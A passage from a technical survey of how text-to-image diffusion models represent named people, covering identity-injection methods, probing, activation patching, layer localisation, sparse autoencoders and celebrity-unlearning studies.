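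Two methods for adding new people to an image generator show that such directions also affect the pictures. For *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023) collected about 1,500 celebrity names and kept the 691 that Stable Diffusion could draw consistently. They worked with the vectors that the CLIP text encoder looks up for each token, before it mixes in information from other tokens, so "Foster" has the same vector whether the prompt is about Jodie or Norman.

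The researchers kept two tokens per name, roughly a first name and a surname, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the celebrities' tokens vary most. A new person then gets two invented tokens:

$$
\hat v_k=\bar C_k+\sum_{x=1}^{512}\alpha_k^x\,b_k^x,\qquad k=1,2
$$

Here $\bar C_k$ is the average of the celebrities' tokens at position $k$, the $b_k^x$ are the directions, and the $\alpha_k^x$ are the new person's 1,024 coefficients. A small network learns to compute the coefficients from an ArcFace embedding of a single photo, while the text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen.

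Most of the test faces came from another image generator, so Stable Diffusion could not have seen these people in training. The frozen denoiser still drew them in new scenes and alongside real celebrities. The likeness was loose, with an average similarity of 0.21 to the target photo. An older method that learns a token without the celebrity directions scored 0.30, but its pictures followed the prompt much less well. The "subspace" also covers most of the space, 512 of 768 directions. Using only 64 directions roughly halved the similarity and using 256 lowered it further, so the results don't point to a small, well-defined set of directions for identity.

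Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MagicNaming*, worked at the other end of the encoder, with the vectors that SDXL's denoiser receives. They took the vectors at a celebrity's name from one prompt, inserted them into another, and got the same celebrity in the new scene. They then collected about 810,000 photos of 42,000 celebrities and trained a network to predict a person's name vectors from a photo. To use the prediction $F$ for someone new, they exaggerate its difference from the average name:

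$$
F'=F_{\text{mean}}+\delta\,(F-F_{\text{mean}}),\qquad \delta=5
$$

They then rescale the result and insert it at the start of the prompt. Blending two people's vectors produced a fictional person who stayed recognisable from picture to picture and whose looks changed with the ratio of the blend.

The blending counts against the idea that a name vector works like a library call number. A book whose call number is halfway between two others doesn't necessarily contain a mixture of their contents. In these models, points between real names produce new faces, and the average of the celebrity tokens still produces a face. The denoiser seems to treat name vectors as coordinates, with a generic person near the middle. An invented name like "Jolie Fuster" might then be closer to the middle than a famous one. Neither group tested this by measuring how far real and perturbed names are from the average.

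*MagicNaming* reports a consistency score of 0.56, compared with 0.34 for plain SDXL, but this score may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues calculated it by comparing each of 1,000 pictures with another picked at random from the rest. The pictures show 20 people, so if the researchers did exactly what they describe, about 95 per cent of the comparisons were between different people, and a method that made everyone look alike would also score well. The average similarity to the reference photos, 0.40, is more relevant, but it is hard to interpret without the same figure for plain SDXL.

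It is also uncertain which positions carry the likeness. Zhao and colleagues define a "name" as the first eight positions of the encoder's output, which for a short name includes some of the padding. Kim and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the padding vectors from the OpenCLIP encoder kept much of the prompt's meaning, while those from CLIP and T5 mostly did not. They studied described characters, such as a girl with wavy blonde hair, rather than named people. But SDXL also has an OpenCLIP encoder, so a researcher who changes only the vector at "Foster" may leave a second copy of the identity in the padding.

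### Reading a name with a linear probe

A linear probe could test whether an encoder treats known and unknown names differently. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the procedure might be:

1. Choose names that the model can draw, judged by reference similarity, and pair each with a perturbed name.
2. Put every name into the same sentence, run only the text encoder, and save the vector $h$ at the last token of the name from one layer.
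3. Using some of the pairs, fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ is close to 1 for real names and close to 0 for invented ones.
4. Measure the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

The last step is essential because a linear probe on vectors of 768 numbers can generally fit any labelling of up to 769 names, even a random one. Its accuracy on the names it was trained on is therefore uninformative.

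A similar mistake is easy to make when each name appears in several sentences. If sentences with "Jodie Foster" are in both the training and test sets, the probe may simply learn that her name belongs on the "real" side. To check for this, the researcher tosses a coin for each name, gives it the resulting label in every sentence, and trains the same kind of probe on these control labels. If the probe predicts the control labels as well as it tells real names from invented ones, it has memorised the names. Keeping all the sentences with one name in the same set prevents this, and accuracy on the control labels should then fall to about 50 per cent.

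Control labels don't rule out every shortcut. "Fuster" may break into different tokens from "Foster", and a probe might detect rare tokens rather than information about people. Parts of words also carry meaning. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 hundreds of made-up words. Words built from familiar English sounds and endings produced more consistent pictures than random pronounceable strings did. For "broomix", all 16 pictures showed characters in the style of Franco-Belgian comics, presumably because the word ends like "Asterix" and "Obelix". An invented name could likewise produce a consistent face only because of its parts.

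A second useful control is shuffled names such as "Jodie Elba", which combines parts of two famous names but belongs to nobody well known. A third is well-known people whom the generator cannot draw, because they show whether the probe is detecting a familiar name or a face the generator can draw. For FLUX.1, Casey Wilson would be a good choice. If the probe groups her with the people FLUX.1 can draw, it is detecting familiarity, and FLUX.1's ability to produce a likeness must depend on something else.

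Another probe could test whether the name's vector encodes the face itself by using it to predict the person's ArcFace embedding. The results should be compared with predictions based only on gender, age and ethnicity. Given what Rubab and colleagues found, CLIP's name vectors should clearly beat this baseline for people the probe has not seen. T5's might not, which would be good evidence that the denoiser supplies the rest of the face.

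A generator may not use information that a probe can read. Rubab and colleagues gave the CLIP image vectors of celebrity photos to two generators that draw from such vectors. The resulting faces had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.11 and 0.10 to the originals, compared with 0.49 for two real photos of the same person and 0.08 for photos of different people. The faces barely matched the originals, even though most celebrities can be named from CLIP's image vectors. The naming test used a smaller CLIP model than the generators do, so the comparison is not perfect.

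To find out whether the denoiser uses what a probe has found, a researcher has to change it. With $w$ scaled to length 1, she can remove the probe's direction from the name's vector,

$$
h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w,
$$

and generate the picture again from the same seed. If Foster's likeness disappears, and removing a random direction does not have the same effect, the denoiser was relying on that direction or on something closely tied to it. Zhao and colleagues' transplants are an intervention of this kind on whole vectors, and causal tracing applies the idea to the encoder's layers one at a time.

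### Reaching a face without the name

All of this assumes that the prompt contains the name. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a name has probably also learned other facts about the person, such as the roles an actor has played. "The actress who played Clarice Starling" refers to Jodie Foster without naming her, and a language-model encoder may well link the description to her.

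Fraser tried to generate Marilyn Monroe's likeness with Stable Diffusion 1.5 by describing her looks, without using her name or any photos of her. He prompted the model with phrases such as "platinum blonde", "beauty mark" and "1950s Hollywood glamour", picked the pictures that looked most like Monroe, and used them to train a LoRA, a small set of add-on weights. He then generated new pictures with the LoRA and repeated the process. The share of pictures that resembled her was 8 per cent in the first round, about 60 per cent in the second, about 70 per cent in the third and 53 per cent in the fourth. By then, the prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography" often produced someone who looked like her.

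Fraser concludes that the model represents Monroe as an intersection of features as well as under her name. But he knew what she looked like, and his choices introduced that knowledge into the training data at every round. The same procedure might produce a lookalike of someone the model had never seen, but he did not test this. Only the first round tests the original model, and 9 of its 111 pictures resembled her. Many women with that hair and make-up would look somewhat like Monroe. His ArcFace scores compare the generated faces with one another, so they measure consistency rather than likeness to the real Monroe.

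Fraser also found that the face sometimes changed abruptly as he increased the strength of the LoRA, and he infers that identities have sharp boundaries inside the model. That seems to conflict with the gradual blending in *MagicNaming*. But he used only three seeds, and strengthening a LoRA affects the denoiser differently from moving between two name vectors.

Celeb Basis is stronger evidence that a model can generate a particular face without the person's name, because it keeps the original weights frozen and targets a specific photo. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method could defeat attempts to erase a person from a model. If the erasure only breaks the link between the words "Jodie Foster" and her face, other vectors may still make the denoiser produce it. A circuit traced from the name would likewise cover only one route to the face, and the part that all routes share would have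 to be in the denoiser.

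## Which layers of the image generator carry a person's likeness?

The denoiser in early versions of Stable Diffusion has about 70 layers, and FLUX.1's has 57 blocks. The usual way to find out which of them matter for a face is activation patching. To test one layer with "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster", a researcher needs three runs from the same seed:

1. In the clean run, the prompt names Foster, and the program saves the layer's activation at every denoising step.
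2. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Fuster, or it names Foster but the researcher adds random noise to the vectors at her name.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted one until it reaches the chosen layer. There the program puts in the saved activation from the clean run, and the computation continues from that point.

She then repeats the third run for every other layer. If $s$ is the reference similarity to Foster, the share of the likeness that layer $\ell$ restores is

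$$
R_\ell=\frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}}(\ell)-s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}}-s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}.
$$

With similarities of 0.45 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the patched run, the layer restores half of the likeness. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fraction for language models, with the probability of the correct word in place of $s$. For someone the model can't draw, such as Casey Wilson in FLUX.1, the denominator would be close to zero.

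Patching in the other direction, by copying an activation from the Fuster run into the Foster run, shows whether the likeness depends on that layer. The two tests can give different results if either of two layers can supply the face, because restoring one brings Foster back but disrupting one changes little. Language models may recall facts in a similar way. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes their recall as redundant and spread over non-adjacent layers.

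Copying a layer's activations may restore Foster's face even if that layer doesn't store her likeness. The activations in the denoiser's last layers already contain most of the noise prediction for her picture, so copying them at every step would reproduce the picture no matter which earlier layer supplied her features.

### Restoring one layer at a time

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of patching for language models that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). For a prompt about an object in the style of Van Gogh, they added noise to the vectors at the painter's name and then restored one layer at a time.

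The researchers' 1,344 captions covered objects, artistic styles, colours and animals' actions, and named people only to specify an artist's style. They scored each picture by CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the original caption. To set the score threshold, they asked people to judge the pictures for ten prompts of each kind.

Layers that could restore the content were spread across the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and different layers restored different types of content. The first self-attention layer, where parts of the image exchange information with each other, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Many of the effective layers were self-attention or convolutional layers. Cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect, except for one in the middle block that restored actions.

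In a further test, the researchers added noise to the text vectors of the entire prompt, and restoring certain layers still produced something close to the original picture. Those layers must have been carrying information about the picture, since the prompt no longer described it. The spread across the U-Net may therefore show where this information travels more than where the model stores its knowledge.

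In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the content. Basu and colleagues then changed a weight matrix in that layer so that "the President of the United States" would produce Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. The average CLIP-Score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and Biden's rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Similar edits to the other 11 self-attention layers did not have the intended effect.

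The first layer may not contain anyone's face, since Toker and colleagues saw Steve Jobs's facial details only in images from the later layers. Repairing the first layer gives all the later ones something closer to their normal input, and they may then produce the likeness.

### Changing the prompt for a few layers

The pattern in the text encoder did not hold for newer models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. Only about 5 per cent of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore the content, and none in DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

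They therefore developed another method, LocoGen. It gives the text vectors of a different prompt to a window of neighbouring cross-attention layers, while the others still receive the original prompt's vectors. A model with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M-m+1$ possible windows of $m$ layers. The researchers look for the smallest window that changes the picture in the intended way.

The test closest to identity covered "facts", the paper's term for who holds an office. The main prompt asked for the British monarch, whom the model drew as Queen Elizabeth II, while the layers in the window received "Prince Charles" instead. A second pair of prompts used the President of the United States and "Joe Biden" in the same way. The table shows the first layer of the best window for each kind of content.

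| Model | Facts | Objects | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 6 (monarch), 12 (president) | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

The windows were two to five layers long. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers were enough to change who appeared. Five raters looked at 132 pairs of images, covering all three kinds of content, and confirmed the change in 93 per cent of cases.

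This result need not contradict the 2023 causal tracing finding that cross-attention mattered little, because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing restores one layer while the other cross-attention layers still receive the noisy name, and it favours layers that already carry the picture. LocoGen intervenes only where the text enters the U-Net, so it finds the layers that take in the information that determines who appears. That information could be a description of the face or a cue from which later layers produce such a description.

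The evidence on people is also limited, since it comes from two offices, monarch and president, and relies mostly on CLIP-Score. In DeepFloyd the two depended on different layers, so a range of layers found for one person might not work for another.

### Thirty celebrities in three diffusion transformers

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that name famous people. Its dataset, LOCK, covers 30 celebrities, including Albert Einstein, Taylor Swift and Barack Obama, as well as artistic styles, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. Each celebrity has 20 prompts for finding the relevant blocks and 25 for testing them. Every prompt also has a neutral version, with "a person" in place of the name.

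The models were PixArt-α (28 blocks, with a T5 encoder), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (ten blocks, with a small language model as its encoder). Because T5 is PixArt-α's only encoder, most of what distinguishes Einstein's face must come from the denoiser.

To rank the blocks, the researchers measure how much each token of the name changes the image. For text token $j$ and image token $i$ in a given block, the attention contribution is

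$$
\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Bigl\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Bigr\rVert_2 .
$$

A block runs $H$ attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In head $h$, $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that image token $i$ gives to text token $j$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's output back into the block's format. The formula adds the text token's contributions from all the heads and takes the length of the resulting vector. A token with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector contributes little, and so does one whose effects in different heads cancel out.

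The researchers average over image tokens, prompts and seeds to get one score per block. They then generate the test images again, giving the $K$ highest-scoring blocks the neutral prompt. If Einstein disappears, his likeness depended on the information those blocks received from the original prompt.

The ranking measures how much a name changes the image but not what it changes. A high score for "Einstein" could reflect his hair, a blackboard behind him or a black-and-white photo. Zarei and colleagues checked the ranking against a brute-force search of every window of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. For artistic styles, the top six blocks in the ranking lowered the CLIP-Score by 0.0194, which is 84 per cent of the 0.0232 drop from the best window. The ranking was about 28 times faster than the search.

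Across all six kinds of content, the knowledge was concentrated in a few of SANA's blocks and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, giving the top blocks the neutral prompt removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters much more easily than animals. The paper plots how the celebrity scores change as $K$ grows to about half of each model's blocks, but gives no exact values.

The number of blocks involved varied a good deal between painters. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks. Celebrities may vary just as much, though the researchers made this comparison only for painters.

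They used CLIP and LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, to decide whether a celebrity was still in the picture. Neither compares the face with a photo, so an old man with a moustache and wild white hair might pass as Einstein even if his face were wrong, and the real likeness could vanish without a large drop in the score. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, would be a better measure here, despite its own biases.

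The neutral prompt has a similar problem. Replacing "Queen Elizabeth II" with "a person" removes her sex, age and crown as well as her face, so the blocks the test identifies could be responsible for any of these. A perturbed name would usually keep more of those other attributes and so test the face more specifically.

The number of blocks is also hard to interpret for FLUX. The researchers run the neutral prompt separately and copy its text vectors into the chosen blocks of the main run. But each FLUX block passes its text vectors on to the next, so the replacement could remove the name from every later block as well. The copied vectors have also taken in information from the neutral run's partly generated image, which may show someone else. For copyrighted characters, replacing the vectors in two blocks was enough to lower the CLIP-Score noticeably, but if the replacement carries over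 to later blocks, this doesn't show that those two blocks contain the knowledge.

A block's role can also differ between models. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) altered the activations of individual blocks in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. In both models, the effect depended on which block was altered, but the blocks that affected a given attribute in one did not match those in the other.

### Writing a new person into the weights

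Another approach is to fine-tune a model on a new person and see how its weights change. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) built about 65,000 synthetic identities from portraits in the CelebA dataset. They generated several images of each identity and fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set.

They trained only the query and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, and allowed only the simplest kind of change, a LoRA of rank one. For a value matrix $W_V$ and a text vector $c$, the new value vector is

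$$
c\,(W_V+b\,a)=c\,W_V+(c\cdot b)\,a,
$$

where $b$ is a column and $a$ a row of learned numbers. The change adds the same direction $a$ to every token's value vector, by an amount that depends on how well the token matches $b$. Together with similar changes to the queries, these directions are enough to make the model draw a particular new person, although the rest of the denoiser and the text encoder stay the same.

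Each person is therefore represented by about 100,000 numbers, the learned changes to the model's weights. Dravid and colleagues reduced these to their 1,000 main directions of variation and found that the resulting space was fairly linear. Random points in it gave models that each consistently drew a new person. Moving in particular directions added a beard or narrowed the eyes while keeping the person recognisable.

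They also searched this space for points that matched 100 real people, using one photo of each. The average similarity to the person, measured with the face recognition network FaceNet, was 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.43 with one photo and 0.69 with several.

The results extend what *MagicNaming* and Celeb Basis found for name vectors. A model seems to have a general ability to draw faces, and a fairly small set of numbers can select a particular face, whether they are in the prompt's vectors or in the weights that process those vectors. But the experiment can't show where Stable Diffusion stores the faces it learned in its original training, because the researchers chose the cross-attention layers in advance and fine-tuning other layers might have worked too.

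### When does the face become fixed?

A layer may matter at some denoising steps and not at others. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) studied timing by changing the prompt partway through denoising. For example, they started with "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and asked a vision-language model whether the person in the final image was old. If the switch comes too late, the new word has no effect.

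One study tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models, including SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Style, weather and time of day became fixed early in the generation process, and age and gender became fixed in the middle. The study's categories did not include named people.

A person's individual features may become fixed later still. In *UIFace*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that takes a face embedding instead of a text prompt. They supplied the embedding during only part of denoising and used face recognition to measure how similar the pictures of one person were. Supplying it in the early steps hardly increased the similarity, but supplying it in the later steps increased it quickly.

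*Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) points to a similar period. A face recognition network's attention narrows to areas such as the eyes and nose roughly between the halfway point and the last tenth of the image generation process.

*When Few Steps Are Enough* (Zheng, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Zheng varied the number of denoising steps in FLUX.1-dev with an adapter (an added network that feeds a face embedding into the model). The average ArcFace similarity to the target face was 0.015 with one step, 0.505 with four, 0.615 with eight and 0.589 with 28. Zheng concludes that identity forms early and that later steps mostly refine the picture.

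But a four-step run covers the whole path from noise to image, including the late part where *UIFace* found the strongest effect, so it isn't equivalent to the first four steps of a 28-step run. The experiment shows that a model can produce a likeness in few steps, but it doesn't show when the face becomes fixed in a longer run.

None of these studies switched between names. Changing "Jolie Fuster" to "Jodie Foster" at a different denoising step in each run, and scoring the faces with ArcFace, would show how late the name can still introduce her likeness. The reverse switch would show when the likeness no longer depends on the name.

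### Does finding the right layer help to change it?

Researchers often test whether a layer stores a piece of information by editing that layer, and they take a change in the model's output as support. Hase and colleagues tested that assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer restored a fact, then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

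The tracing results barely predicted which edits would work. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

This may be partly because the edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But that can't be the whole explanation, because with three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and the tracing results still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

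Hase and colleagues think causal tracing still shows where a model carries information, but not where an edit can best change it. An edit in one layer may override information from several others.

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) remove styles and objects by changing a small layer that passes the text encoder's output to the denoiser. On FLUX.1-dev, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than earlier methods. The success of this edit does not show that the layer stores what those styles look like. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from drawing Jodie Foster may only block the path from her name to her face.

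*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation by arguing that some methods of finding a location are better than others. In language models, some methods find the components that retrieve a fact, while others find the components that later put it into words. Edits to the retrieval components were more robust, because they kept the information from becoming available in any form.

Some evidence supports localisation in image generators too. In the 2023 study of Stable Diffusion, edits worked as intended only in the text encoder layer that causal tracing had identified. Zarei and colleagues removed painters' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them, used about 30 per cent less memory and did less damage to other styles. But because they compared it with fine-tuning the whole model, the advantage may come from changing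 fewer blocks rather than the right ones. Comparing it with fine-tuning five other blocks would distinguish between the two explanations.

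## Can sparse autoencoders isolate one person?

A layer that restores Jodie Foster's face also carries her age, her hair, her pose and the lighting. Activation patching copies all of this at once, so it can't show which part of the activation makes the face hers. To find that part, a researcher has to split the activation into smaller pieces and check whether one piece, or a small group, appears only for Foster.

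Single neurons usually isolate one person poorly, because many respond to several unrelated things. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) call this the polysemanticity problem in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. Even CLIP's Trump neuron, which is unusually specific, responds weakly to Mike Pence.

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes it as the idea that a model encodes far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers per token to represent all the people, places, objects and styles that a prompt might mention. Any one prompt involves few of these, so the encoder can represent each concept as a direction across many neurons, with directions that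 overlap slightly.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers save many activations from the image generator and train the SAE to rebuild each one from a few parts. The generator itself stays unchanged. For an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, the SAE computes

$$
z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}})\bigr),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}.
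$$

The first formula is the encoder. It turns $h$ into a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the top-k step keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which adds up the matching columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$:

$$
\hat h=b_{\mathrm{pre}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i .
$$

Each column $f_i$ is a feature, and $z_i$ measures how strongly it is active. The matrices and the constants $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ come from training, which minimises

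$$
\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2,\qquad e=h-\hat h .
$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains "dead" features, which stop activating during training and so stop learning, to produce an estimate $\hat e$ of what the active features missed. Instead of a top-k step, older SAEs use a penalty on the sum of the numbers in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero.

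Training uses no labels and nothing in the loss refers to people, so an SAE will learn a separate feature for Foster only if that helps it reconstruct its training activations. The result may also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a person who has one feature in a larger dictionary might be represented by a combination of several in a smaller one. For the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) used 3,072 features with 32 active at a time in one experiment, while *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used 524,288 with 64 active.

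### What SAEs have found in the denoiser

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters SDXL Turbo's denoiser. They recorded how each of the four blocks changed the image activations for 1.5 million prompts. Each prompt has 16 × 16 image positions, so this gave 384 million vectors per block. Each of the main SAEs learned 5,120 features from its block's vectors.

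Adding a multiple of a feature's direction at chosen positions and regenerating the picture shows what the feature does. Features in one block mostly changed the composition, those in another changed the details of objects, and those in a third changed colour and style. Features in the middle block had little visible effect.

The researchers also moved features from one run into another, for example from a picture of a pig into one of a bunny. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did for the same amount of overall change. SAE features also beat a simple method that transfers the activations directly, without an SAE. But that method was highly effective too, and the more SAE features the researchers transferred, the closer the results came to that method's.

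In *SAeUron* (2025), Cywiński and Deja found that an average of 1.9 features per object was enough to tell 20 objects apart accurately at most denoising steps. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on those objects and 50 styles. They scored each feature by its share of the total activation in pictures with a given object, minus its share in pictures without it.

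Suppressing an object's features made a classifier miss the object in 84 per cent of the pictures, while it still recognised the other objects 90 per cent of the time. However, the same number of randomly chosen features also identified objects much better than chance, so information about an object was not confined to its best features. Butterflies and dogs are also much easier to tell apart than two middle-aged actors.

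Dog breeds are a closer comparison. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) passed pet photos through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and found features for particular breeds, including the Keeshond and the Samoyed. These features were clearest in one of the up blocks. The language model GPT-4o judged 47 per cent of the features it examined there to be fine-grained, compared with 25 per cent in the middle block. The denoiser can therefore represent differences between similar animals. But the photos already showed the breed, so the experiment doesn't show how the word "Samoyed" would produce those features in a picture generated from noise.

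### Following features through the denoising steps

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could use the features active at the first step to roughly predict where objects would appear. The overlap between predicted and actual areas averaged about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect.

Changing features early in the process moved objects around. Changing them in the middle altered the style but no longer the layout, and at the end it altered only minor textures. In one middle-stage test, the researchers strengthened the features for "book" in a corner of the picture, and a teacup there became a book. An object could therefore still turn into a different one after its position was fixed. The model might also still be able to change whose face appears at that stage, which would fit the evidence from *UIFace* that a face's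 individual features form late.

Tinaz and colleagues had to make strong changes to move objects reliably. They suspect that the U-Net's skip connections and the empty-prompt pass carry information around the block they edited. So if Foster's face remains after a researcher switches off a "Foster" feature in one block, that feature may still have contributed to the face.

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) tried to follow each feature through the whole process. An activation at one step largely repeats the one before, so an ordinary SAE would spend many features on old information. They fit a linear formula that predicts the activation $a_i$ at one step from $a_{i-1}$ at the previous one, and train the SAE on the first activation and on what the formula misses at each later step:

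$$
r_i=a_i-(W_i a_{i-1}+b_i).
$$

They used six steps, which gives five transitions. With this method, 64 per cent of the features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition, compared with 4 per cent when they trained on the activations directly.

As a test, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent by chance. The same method could show when "Jodie Foster" adds information that "Jolie Fuster" does not. But the five features did not reveal the kind of edit, and the researchers leave open what the features mean and what causal role they play. Their SAE also accounted for only 47 per cent of the variance in the original activations, and the differences between two similar faces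 could lie in the rest.

None of these studies looked for features that represent named people, and their training data probably gave the SAEs little chance to learn any. Three of the studies used prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of model-written captions for web images. Such captions tend to describe "a man in a suit" without naming him.

### Named people in the text encoder

Tian and colleagues trained their SAE on prompts that did name people, using activations from the eighth layer of the text encoder. Of the 57,000 training texts, 20,000 came from putting 200 celebrities' names into 100 templates each. To find the features for Bill Clinton, they took those most active at the tokens of his name and discarded any that were also among the most active for 100 other celebrities or 1,000 ordinary captions. This should remove any feature for politicians in general.

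One experiment removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. A celebrity detector then recognised none of them in the generated pictures, but still recognised 100 other celebrities 89 per cent of the time, the same rate as with the unmodified model.

This second result is weaker evidence for separate features than it appears. The method edits a text vector only if it detects one of the targets in it, so pictures of the other celebrities can stay identical. Tian and colleagues had also used those 100 people to choose which features to discard. The experiment shows that an SAE trained on celebrities' names can tell them apart, but not how the edit would affect similar people if it were applied to their prompts too.

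Kim and Ghadiyaram change every prompt by the same amount. They encode the concept they want to control, multiply its code by a chosen strength $\lambda$, and add the decoded result to the prompt's activation:

$$
h'=h+W_{\mathrm{dec}}\bigl(\lambda\,z_{\mathrm{concept}}\bigr).
$$

A negative $\lambda$ weakens the concept. Kim and Ghadiyaram tested this on nudity, violence and visual styles, and it worked on FLUX.1-dev as well as on models with a U-Net. Subtracting a fixed amount could be a problem when the concept is a person, because a prompt about Bill Gates would lose as much of the "Elon Musk" direction as a prompt about Musk.

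### Counterfactual Feature Steering

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on named people. Its method, CFS, is meant to remove one person from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while leaving similar people alone. Shivam and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 9 of the 12-layer CLIP text encoder, using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. They then removed eight of these celebrities one at a time and tested the effect on four similar people each time.

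| Targets | Neighbours |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk and Bill Gates | each other, plus Bezos, Cook and Zuckerberg |
| Barack Obama and Joe Biden | each other, plus Lincoln, Modi and Trump |
| Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo | each other, plus Modrić, Neymar and Ramos |
| Scarlett Johansson | Kunis, Portman, Stone and Hathaway |
| Bradley Cooper | Gosling, Jackman, Reynolds and Hemsworth |

To remove Musk, the researchers divide the prompts into a "forget" group that names him and a "retain" group with all the others. They score every SAE feature by

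$$
S_i=\frac{m_i^{f}-\lambda_r\,m_i^{r}}{\sigma_i^{f}+\sigma_i^{r}+\varepsilon}.
$$

Here $m_i^f$ and $m_i^r$ are the feature's average activations in the forget and retain groups, $\sigma_i^f$ and $\sigma_i^r$ are the corresponding standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The means and standard deviations are all averaged over the token positions in the prompt. A feature scores well if it is strongly and steadily active when the prompt names Musk. The retain weight $\lambda_r$ sets how much its score drops for being active in other prompts. In the main experiments, $\lambda_r$ is 0.1 and the method keeps the 48 highest-scoring features.

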